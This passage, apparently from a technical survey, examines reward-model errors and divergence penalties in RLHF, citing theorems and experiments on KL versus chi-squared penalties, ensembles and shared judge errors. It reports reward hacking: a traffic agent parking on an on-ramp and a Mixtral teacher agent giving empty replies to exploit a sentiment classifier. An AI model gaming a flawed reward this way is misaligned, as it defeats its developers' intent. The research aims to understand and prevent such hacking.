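| Responses used to refine the rubric | Accuracy, stronger pairs | Accuracy, weaker pairs | Win rate after training |
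|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3 | 66.2 | 21.7 |
| One good pair | 42.2 | 67.9 | 22.4 |
| One great pair | 45.8 | 66.7 | 26.5 |
| Four great pairs | 49.2 | 68.9 | 31.4 |
| Four great and diverse pairs | 47.9 | 69.8 | 34.4 |

Without refinement, the rubrics did much worse on the stronger pairs. The comparison exaggerates how often they preferred the wrong response, because ties count as errors and two strong responses can easily meet the same criteria. Refining with one great pair improved both accuracy at the top and the trained model more than refining with one good pair did, even though it gave lower accuracy on the weaker pairs. That supports the theory. But the most diverse rubrics produced the best trained model despite slightly lower accuracy at the top than the rubrics refined with four great pairs, so accuracy at the top isn't the only thing that matters.

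In longer runs, models trained on the initial rubrics, or on rubrics refined with a single pair, peaked early and then declined rapidly. Models trained on the refined and diverse rubrics declined much later. GPT-4.1 both wrote the criteria and judged the results, so these findings show that the rubrics captured its preferences better, but not necessarily people's.

Chi-squared again gives the largest penalty for concentrating on a small group of top-scoring outputs. If a policy gives 99 per cent of its probability to the top 1 per cent of the reference's outputs, the penalty is 48.5 under chi-squared and 4.5 under KL in either direction.

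### Errors that barely affect training

The theory in *Chasing the Tail* describes the best policy under the penalty. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) follows the policy during training and finds that some reward errors have almost no effect, while others help.

They analyse a single prompt with finitely many possible outputs. Each output y has a vector of features φ(y), and the policy gives it a probability proportional to exp(φ(y)·θ), where θ holds the trainable parameters. Training follows the exact gradient of the average score in very small steps, with no divergence penalty. In the simplest case, the feature vectors are orthogonal and have length 1, so that each output has its own independent logit. The logit then changes at the rate

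π(y) × (score of y − current average score).

If an output scores below the initial average, its logit therefore falls from the start, and it keeps falling because the average score never drops during training. Giving such an output a wrong score usually does little harm if the score stays below average and the output isn't actually one of the best. When outputs share features, a high-scoring output can raise the logit of a similar low-scoring one, so this result holds only if features and scores broadly agree.

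The factor π(y) also makes the effect of an error small when the output is improbable. Suppose the reward model is correct except on a set Z of outputs, where its errors are at most Δ. Shang and colleagues compare training on the reward model with training on the true reward. They prove that the two policies stay within a total variation of ε up to time T if

π₀(Z) ≤ 2ε / (Δ exp(10B²T)),

where B is the length of the longest feature vector. In practice, T is roughly the learning rate times the number of updates. The usual explanation for such a result is that training rarely samples improbable outputs. The theorem is stronger than that, because it holds even when every output contributes to an exact gradient.

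### Why rare outputs can still be dangerous

The theorem is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which the best reverse-KL policy at β = 0.05 almost always produced D, because the two apply to different lengths of training. For the theorem to hold, π₀(Z) must be below a limit that shrinks exponentially with T. With B = 1, an error of 1 and ε = 0.01, an output with an initial probability of one in a million meets that limit only up to about T = 1. By T = 2, its initial probability would have to be below 4 × 10⁻¹¹.

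After that point the theorem gives no guarantee, but the policy doesn't necessarily change quickly. Suppose the policy chooses between D, which has a score of 1, and a single ordinary answer, which has a score of 0, and each has its own independent logit. D's probability p then grows at the rate 2p²(1 − p)². If p starts at one in a million, it reaches one half only at about T = 500,000. With enough training, D still ends up in almost every response. A developer who stops early may never see the error, even though the best policy exploits it completely.

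D can rise much faster if outputs share features. Training on common outputs then also changes the logits of rare ones, and a rare output's probability can grow by a constant factor per unit of time. At that rate, a millionfold increase takes time proportional to the logarithm of a million rather than to a million. For example, a reward model may be right that somewhat longer answers are better. As the policy learns to write them, very long answers, once rare, also become common. If the reward model overrates very long answers, this error had no effect at the start of training but now begins to affect it.

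Adversarial searches can also avoid the slow start. Bukharin and colleagues trained an adversary on an objective that directly rewarded the difference between two reward models' scores, so even a small step toward a strange output increased its reward.

### Mediocre outputs

Some reward errors speed up training. Suppose one output is excellent but very improbable, another is mediocre but much more likely, and all the others are bad. Both of the first two score above average, but the mediocre output's logit rises faster at first because of the factor π(y), which reduces the probability of the excellent output. Once the policy produces the mediocre output almost every time, the average score is close to that output's score, so training nearly stops.

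Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long when outputs have independent logits. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre output the lowest possible score, the policy moves directly to the excellent one. In their simulation, the true rewards were 1, 0.8 and −1. Training on these rewards stalled at the mediocre output, and changing its score from 0.8 to −1 removed the stall.

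The proof shows that reaching the excellent output takes time of at least order p^(−14/13) with the correct score and at most order p⁻¹ with the wrong one, where p is the excellent output's initial probability. The difference between these times grows without limit as p shrinks, but their guaranteed ratio grows slowly, increasing by a factor of about 2.9 when p becomes a million times smaller. Similarity between the outputs also matters. The mediocre output can prevent the policy from ever reaching the excellent one if their features point in opposing directions, but it need not hinder the policy if they share features.

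The same mechanism makes another error harmful. If the reward model gives a middling score to a bad output that is more probable than the best one, training can stall on the bad output, even though the best output still has the highest score and training would eventually reach the correct policy. Scoring a bad output above the best one is worse, because training then leads to the wrong policy.

Shang and colleagues tested the idea by comparing two rewards for training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on prompts with two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each constraint met, and the other gave a point only if the response met both. When one constraint was much easier for the initial model, the half-point reward could lead the model to learn only that one, while the stricter reward led it to learn both. When the constraints were about equally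 easy, both rewards tended to work. There were exceptions, including one where the model quickly learned both constraints from the half-point reward but failed to learn them from the stricter one.

### Accuracy that accounts for harm

Reward-model benchmarks usually report how often the model scores the preferred answer above the rejected ones. Shang and colleagues propose a *harm-aware accuracy*, which doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if all the rejected answers score below the initial policy's average. Suppose that average is 0.2, the preferred answer scores −0.3 and the rejected one scores −0.1. Ordinary accuracy counts this as an error, but harm-aware accuracy doesn't, because training should make both answers less likely. That can still be harmful if the preferred answer is one of the best available and training needed to make it more likely, and harm-aware accuracy misses this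 harm.

They trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with each of 13 reward models, using another reward model as the ground truth. Harm-aware accuracy was usually better than ordinary accuracy at predicting which reward model would produce the largest improvement, but its correlation with the improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

A further version gives less weight to pairs of answers that are improbable under the initial policy, since errors on those should matter less. It didn't consistently help, but that isn't strong evidence against the theorem. The weights use each answer's average probability per token, so they barely differ between probable and improbable answers. For example, if one 500-token answer has an average log-probability of −0.1 per token and another has −0.2, the first is about 5 × 10²¹ times as probable, but their weights are 0.90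 and 0.82.

The choice of test data mattered more. Accuracy on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark, predicted training results much less well than accuracy on examples from the policy's own training set did. Shang and colleagues suggest that benchmarks often lack the prompts and outputs that matter for a particular policy, and that rankings alone may contain too little information about the size of the rewards.

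## When the penalty's prices match the reward model's uncertainty

A divergence penalty uses no information about which outputs the reward model has misjudged. It can still have the right size if the likely error on an output depends on the output's reference probability in the same way the penalty does. The penalty and the likely error match exactly in one simple case.

### One estimate per output

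Suppose people rate n outputs drawn from the reference policy. Each rating is the output's true value plus independent noise with variance σ². The reward model doesn't generalize across outputs, so it scores each one by the average of that output's ratings. Output y appears about nπ₀(y) times, so the error in its score has variance of about σ²/(nπ₀(y)).

When the policy changes by δ, the estimated gain in reward is Σ δ(y) r̂(y). The errors on different outputs are independent, so their variances add:

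variance of the estimated gain = (σ²/n) Σ δ(y)²/π₀(y).

The sum is the local quadratic form, which is twice the chi-squared penalty D, so the error in the estimated gain has a standard deviation of σ√(2D/n). The chi-squared penalty matches this uncertainty for changes of any size, and the two KL penalties match it as long as every ratio stays close to 1. With 10,000 ratings and σ = 1, moving 0.10 of the probability from A to B has a chi-squared penalty of 0.0244, and the error in the estimated gain has a standard deviation of 0.0022.

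Pairwise comparisons lead to the same formula. If the outputs are so close in quality that each comparison is nearly a coin toss, n comparisons of pairs drawn from the reference give a variance of (2/n) Σ δ²/π₀. Comparisons determine rewards only up to an additive constant, but that constant cancels out.

This derivation also determines the penalty coefficient. A developer who subtracts λ times the variance from the estimated gain is using a chi-squared penalty with β = 2λσ²/n, so β should halve when the number of ratings doubles. Subtracting k standard deviations instead gives a penalty proportional to √D. This penalty has a nonzero slope at the reference, so the policy stays there unless the standard deviation of the scores exceeds kσ/√n.

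Even in this ideal case, the match fails for outputs that are too rare to appear in the data. With 10,000 ratings, D has a 99 per cent chance of never appearing, and the formula gives its score a standard error of 10. But a developer who knows that true rewards typically vary by about τ can't be that uncertain. Including that knowledge gives an error variance of σ²/(nπ₀ + σ²/τ²). If σ and τ are both 1, the variance for D is 0.99 instead of 100. The chi-squared weight 1/π₀ keeps growing as outputs get rarer, but the appropriate weight on δ² levels off once an output's probability falls well below 1/n.

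### When outputs share features

Real reward models generalize, so an error on one output usually comes with similar errors on others. Let Σ now stand for the covariance matrix of the errors, with one row and one column for each output. The variance of the estimated gain is then

δᵀΣδ,

which reduces to the earlier formula only when errors on different outputs are independent.

Suppose reward depends on only two features, whether an answer is long or short and whether it uses bullet points or plain text. The reward model estimates one weight for each feature from 10,000 ratings with σ = 1. The rated answers came from an older model, and 99 per cent of them were either long with bullets or short and plain. The developer can therefore tell that people like long bulleted answers, but not whether they like the length or the bullets. The developer now uses a reference policy that produces all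 four combinations equally often.

The table compares three shifts that each move 0.1 of the probability. The third column gives the standard error the penalty would imply if each output had its own estimate, and the last column gives the actual standard error.

| Shift | Chi-squared penalty | Implied error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short plain to long bulleted | 0.04 | 0.0028 | 0.0020 |
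| Short bulleted to long plain | 0.04 | 0.0028 | 0.020 |
| Short plain to a single long bulleted answer with probability one in a million | 5,000 | 1.0 | 0.0020 |

The first two shifts have the same penalty, but the gain from the second is ten times as uncertain because it depends on the difference between two weights that the data barely separate. The third has an enormous penalty because the answer is rare, but its gain is as well measured as that of the first because the answer's features are familiar.

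The second mismatch arises because the reference no longer resembles the rated data. If the two were alike, long plain answers would be rare under the reference, and the penalty for the same small shift would be 50 times as large, matching the uncertainty exactly. More generally, the penalty never understates the uncertainty if the ratings come from the reference and the features capture everything that affects reward. This follows from the Gauss–Markov theorem, because a least-squares fit to all the ratings is at least as precise as separate averages.

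A penalty based on Σ is better than one based on 1/π₀ only if the features include whatever makes a bad output bad, which is a demanding condition. If the rare answer in the last row had gibberish in the middle and neither feature registered it, the calculated error would still be 0.0020, but the actual error could be any size.

### The argument for divergence penalties

Without the exact match, the argument for a divergence penalty rests on three premises:

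- reward errors can be large on outputs that the reference seldom produces;
- the penalty rises when the policy produces more of those outputs;
- it rises faster than the damage they do.

The premise about rare outputs requires only that the reward model could make large errors on them. A developer can check the reward model on samples from the reference, but this gives little information about outputs that never appear in the samples. Much of the evidence on where reward models go wrong seems to contradict the premise, but it doesn't rule out such errors. Reward models overrate length and agreement with the user, which are common, and they score most long responses sensibly, although nearly every such response is individually rare. Because the argument for the premise concerns the worst case, it doesn't justify relying on the penalty to control errors on common outputs.

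Whether the penalty rises for rarer outputs depends on the divergence. Total variation and forward KL barely depend on how rare an output was. Reverse KL and chi-squared do, but only through the probability the reference model assigns to the output, which may be wrong.

The main objection to the last premise is that reward-model errors may be heavy-tailed, in which case the damage under reverse KL can grow much faster than the penalty. A chi-squared penalty prevents this if the errors have finite variance. However, it also stops training from favoring equally rare outputs whose high scores are correct, so a developer who uses it gives up some real improvement.

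### Can the reference's probabilities be trusted?

The reference policy is usually trained to imitate people, and penalizing divergence from it is meant to keep the new policy close to what those people would do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that an imitator gives too much probability to things the people would never do, especially in situations it hasn't seen.

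Part of the problem is the direction of the divergence. Imitation training minimizes KL(people‖imitator), so if people never produce D and the imitator gives it a probability of one in a million, the training loss rises by only a millionth of a nat. A new policy that matches the imitator has zero KL(policy‖imitator) but infinite KL(policy‖people). If people instead produced D with a probability of one in a trillion, a policy that raised it to 0.01 would have a KL(policy‖people) of 0.22 nats, compared with a KL(policy‖imitator) of 0.082.

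Their main theorem concerns an idealized Bayesian imitator, which assigns weight to every computable hypothesis about how people behave, with more weight on shorter programs. For any program that fits the data, a second program can make the same predictions until an event that has never happened before, and then switch to maximizing reward. If the extra instructions take k bits, the second program's weight is at least 2⁻ᵏ times the first's. The data can't lower this ratio, because both programs have made identical predictions so far.

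When the event occurs, the imitator therefore assigns probability at least 2⁻ᵏ to reward-maximizing behaviour. A policy that switches to that behaviour has a total KL of at most k bits, or about 0.69k nats, over the rest of its existence. If k were 100, the penalty at β = 0.05 would be at most about 3.5 units of reward, and an agent that runs for long enough could easily collect more than that.

More training data barely helps, because the policy needs only some simple event that is still unprecedented. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

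No real language model is this kind of imitator, and the theorem shows only that such policies exist. Cohen and colleagues therefore tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. An agent played a teacher in a conversation of up to 256 tokens and received reward from a sentiment classifier for a student's positive replies. Mixtral was both the student and the reference policy. The agent's network kept the total reverse KL for the conversation within a fixed limit.

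With a budget of 20 nats, the agent playing the teacher learned to give empty replies. The student then gave empty replies too, which the classifier scored as neutral, at 0.5 out of 1. The agent used much of its budget to start this pattern, and each further empty reply added little divergence. It also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more exchanges and therefore more rewards. With 10 nats, it followed the same strategy less completely. GPT-3.5, as judge, preferred Mixtral's own teacher to the 20-nat agent in 88.7 per cent of comparisons and to the 10-nat agent in 84.7 per cent.

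The result illustrates the earlier point about changes of plan. With the same total KL budget, silence was about as common in longer conversations as in shorter ones at 10 nats, and more common at 20. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the total KL rather than the KL per token.

The result is weaker evidence that Mixtral's probabilities were wrong. Cohen and colleagues reason that 10 nats corresponds to one conversation in 22,000, and that repeated silence from a teacher must be rarer than that in real data. But the 10-nat agent was silent only part of the time. The corresponding frequency for the 20-nat agent is one in 485 million, and it is hard to know whether silent teachers are rarer than that in real transcripts.

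### A more cautious reference

Cohen and colleagues propose changing the reference instead of the divergence. Their reference considers every hypothesis about the people that is still plausible given the data, and gives each action the *lowest* probability that any of these hypotheses assigns it. If three plausible hypotheses give D probabilities of 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, the cautious reference uses 10⁻⁹.

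If the true description of the people is among the plausible hypotheses, the cautious reference never gives an action more probability than the people do. Every log-ratio measured against it is therefore at least as large as the one measured against the people, so a KL limit relative to the cautious reference is at least as strict as the same limit relative to the people. If the people would never take an action, a policy with finite KL from the cautious reference never takes it either.

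These minimum probabilities usually sum to less than one. The remainder is the probability that the agent asks a person for help, and an earlier theorem shows that these requests become rare over time. Nobody has a practical way to compute this reference for a language model. Cohen and colleagues mention a set of separately trained models as a possible approximation, but are reluctant to recommend it where a catastrophe is possible, since the set may leave out the hypothesis that matters.

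### A guarantee from correlation

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) give the most direct support for the premise that the penalty grows faster than the damage, with a theorem in *Correlated Proxies*. They assume only that the score and the true reward have a positive correlation r over the reference policy's behaviour. Outside that behaviour, the score can be wrong by any amount.

Measure the score and the true reward in standard deviations under the reference. The score then equals r times the true reward plus a remainder, which is uncorrelated with the true reward and has variance 1 − r². By the covariance bound used earlier, the average of this remainder can rise by at most √(2(1 − r²)D), where D is the chi-squared penalty. Subtracting it from the rise in score gives

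true gain ≥ (score gain − √(2(1 − r²)D)) / r.

If the score rises by one standard deviation at D = 0.5, the true reward rises by at least 0.63 standard deviations when r is 0.9 and by at least 0.27 when r is 0.5. If the same rise in score requires D = 2, the guaranteed gain in true reward is only 0.14 standard deviations when r is 0.9, and the theorem allows a fall when r is 0.5.

The bound suggests subtracting a multiple of √(2D) from the score, with a coefficient equal to the score's standard deviation times √(1 − r²). A more accurate reward model therefore needs a weaker penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues also show that if a reward model's mean squared error is a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, then r is at least 1 − ε. A developer could therefore estimate r by checking scores on reference outputs.

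Long responses make the bound much weaker. In the earlier example, a slight change of wording across 500 tokens gave a chi-squared penalty of about 72. Even with r = 0.9, the score would have to rise by more than 5 standard deviations before the theorem guaranteed any improvement.

### Actions and visited states

Laidlaw and colleagues measure divergence between two policies' *occupancy measures*, the proportion of time each policy spends in each state taking each action. Penalties in reinforcement learning more often compare the policies' action probabilities within each state and average the result over time.

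A small change in actions can greatly alter where an agent spends its time. Suppose an agent leaves a safe state with probability 0.01 at each step, and training raises this to 0.02. The reverse KL between the two action distributions is only 0.004, but in Laidlaw and colleagues' construction, with a discount factor of 0.99, the time spent in the safe state falls by a third. As the discount factor approaches 1 and the leaving probabilities shrink correspondingly, the divergence per step tends to zero, but the time in the safe state still falls by about a third.

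They use this construction to prove that no penalty on the average action-level f-divergence guarantees an improvement in true reward, for any choice of f and any scaling. The result depends on averaging over steps. If the developer instead sums the reverse KL over the episode, with the same discounting, the total is at least as large as the reverse KL between occupancy measures, by the data-processing inequality. Cohen and colleagues found the same reason to watch total KL when they studied conversations.

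Laidlaw and colleagues prove that action-level and occupancy KL are equal for a chatbot that gives one response to each prompt. The whole response can count as a single action, and even if each token is an action, only one sequence of tokens leads to each partial response. An agent that uses tools can reach the same situation by several routes, or get different results from the same action, so the choice between them matters for such agents.

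### Testing chi-squared against KL

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in five environments, each with a flawed reward and a known true one. In the traffic simulator, the flawed reward was average speed, and an unpenalized policy learned to park a car on the highway's on-ramp so that traffic already on the highway could move freely. The table gives the median true reward over five random seeds; higher is better. A separate network estimated the occupancy ratios.

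| Environment | Reference | KL, actions | Chi-squared, actions | KL, states and actions | Chi-squared, states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Small gridworld | 5.86 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
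| Language model | 16.37 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as actions | same as actions |

In insulin dosing, nearly all the improvement came from measuring divergence over states as well as actions, and chi-squared added little. Over actions alone, chi-squared was no better than KL in three of the five environments, and it made a large difference only in the gridworld. In a version that compared states without actions, KL did better than chi-squared in the pandemic simulator (−10.24 versus −10.68).

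For each penalty, Laidlaw and colleagues tried a range of coefficients and reported the one with the highest true reward. This compares each penalty fairly at its best, but not at matched strengths, because the policies may have ended at different distances from the reference. Real developers can't choose the coefficient this way, since they don't observe the true reward. Training also departed from the theory by clipping the penalty term and trimming the most extreme 1 per cent of ratios in each tail from the chi-squared estimate. Both steps weaken the main advantage of chi-squared, which is its response to very large ratios.

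The language-model test used a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, a 70-million-parameter reward model, and an 8-billion-parameter model as the true reward. Without a penalty, true reward fell to 9.16. GPT-4o-mini also compared the trained models with the reference. The median win rate was 52.8 per cent for chi-squared and 51.5 per cent for KL, but the lowest was 52.0 per cent for chi-squared and 11.9 per cent for KL. Chi-squared was therefore more reliable across seeds, though hardly better in the typical run.

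It is less clear that the KL runs used the usual penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues add a term to the training loss for each sampled response, which is log t + 1/t − 1 for KL and t + 1/t − 2 for chi-squared, where t is the probability ratio. Averaged over the policy's samples, both terms have the right value. Their gradients are another matter, the problem that *A Comedy of Estimators* describes. Differentiating the KL term on samples from the current policy gives, on average, the gradient of *forward* KL:

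E_π[(1 − 1/t) ∇log π] = −E_π₀[∇log π] = ∇KL(π₀‖π).

The same calculation for the other term gives the gradient of forward KL plus the chi-squared penalty. If the code follows the published formulas, the experiment compared forward KL, which does little to restrain rare outputs, with and without the chi-squared penalty.

The coefficients provide some evidence that the shape of the chi-squared penalty helps. The best coefficient was 0.0008 for the chi-squared term and 0.025 for the KL term. At equal coefficients, the chi-squared term has twice the curvature of the KL term near the reference, so at these values it penalized small changes about one-sixteenth as much. Yet its runs were more stable, which suggests that a stronger response to large ratios helped.

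### Other comparisons

Most other comparisons of divergences also fail to separate shape from strength, including the tests of χPO and of Rényi penalties described earlier and the simulations by Wu and colleagues.

Wang and colleagues found that the choice of divergence in f-DPO affects calibration, or how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. They also report that f-DPO beats PPO-based methods in *divergence efficiency*, the performance achieved for a given amount of divergence. That measure controls for the penalty's strength, but the comparison here is between training methods rather than penalties.

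To control for penalty strength, one could train models with each penalty at many coefficients and compare their true quality at equal reverse KL, then at equal reward-model score. If chi-squared's advantage disappeared in both comparisons, it would have come only from how strongly the penalty was applied.

### Penalizing uncertainty directly

If the aim is to avoid outputs whose scores are unreliable, a developer can estimate the unreliability and subtract it from the score. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive how much to subtract. They replace the single score with a distribution of plausible rewards, and let an imaginary adversary make that distribution worse at a price of β for each nat of KL. The worst case is

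−β log E[exp(−r/β)],

which equals μ − s²/(2β) if the plausible rewards are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation s.

Unlike a divergence, this adjustment can treat two equally rare outputs differently. With β = 0.05, an output with a score of 1 and s = 1 gets an adjusted score of −9, while one with the same score and reference probability but s = 0.1 gets 0.9. Training can then favor rare outputs that people have tested while discouraging untested ones.

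In practice, s often comes from an *ensemble*, a set of reward models trained separately. The full formula approaches the average of their scores when β is very large and the lowest score when β is very small. In between, the normal approximation can fail badly. Suppose eight of ten models score an output 1 and the other two score it −1. At β = 0.05 the full formula gives −0.92, but the approximation gives −5.8, far below the lowest score. Small ensembles also give poor estimates of disagreement. With five models, the variance estimate has a typical error of 71 per cent.

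Hahami and colleagues derive their result mathematically and do not test it in an experiment. They report that earlier studies by Coste and colleagues and by Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduce reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that the models in an ensemble can fail in the same ways.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses the reward model's internal features instead of an ensemble. Its penalty measures how far a response's features lie from their average under the reference, and gives more weight to directions in which the reference's features vary little. This resembles the covariance penalty δᵀΣδ for a reward that is linear in those features, but it applies to each response rather than to the change in the average. It also takes the covariance from the reference's outputs, while the real uncertainty depends on the reward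 model's training data. In the two-feature example, the reference produces all four kinds of answer equally often, so the penalty would be the same for long plain answers as for long bulleted ones. With the covariance of the training data, it would be much larger for long plain answers.

### Errors that every judge shares

Adding models to an ensemble does not remove an error they all share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) splits each judge's error into a part shared by all judges and a part specific to that judge. Disagreement reveals only the specific part, and averaging reduces only that part. If every judge overrates flattery by the same amount, their scores are identical to those of perfect judges in a world where flattery really is that valuable. The two situations can't be told apart from the scores alone, so a developer needs an outside measure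 of quality.

The shared part can be large. In one test, four judges reduced the variance of the error only as much as 1.5 independent judges would. If every pair of judges has the same correlation, that correlation is about 0.56, and even an unlimited number of such judges would reduce the variance only as much as 1.8 independent ones.

Afrin and Shihab also tested whether penalizing disagreement between judges improves on a plain average of their scores. A small model wrote 32 answers to each school mathematics problem, and five judges scored them. Each rule then picked one answer per problem from the same 32, so the amount of optimization was equal. On 120 test problems, the plain average picked a correct answer 10.0 per cent of the time, the variance penalty and the lowest-score rule each did so 10.8 per cent of the time, and the best single judge did so 7.5 per cent of the time. None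 of these differences from the plain average was statistically clear.

Using all five judges improved on single judges by 2.8 percentage points on average and reduced how much the scores overstated quality. The test was hard for every rule, since the model answered correctly only 3 per cent of the time. It involved only selection, with no training or divergence penalty.

Finding the outside measure is even harder without an answer key. Afrin and Shihab kept two judges, from different model families, out of the ensembles and compared them. The judges' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on the mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so a developer could reach opposite conclusions about the same reward error depending on which judge they used as the standard.
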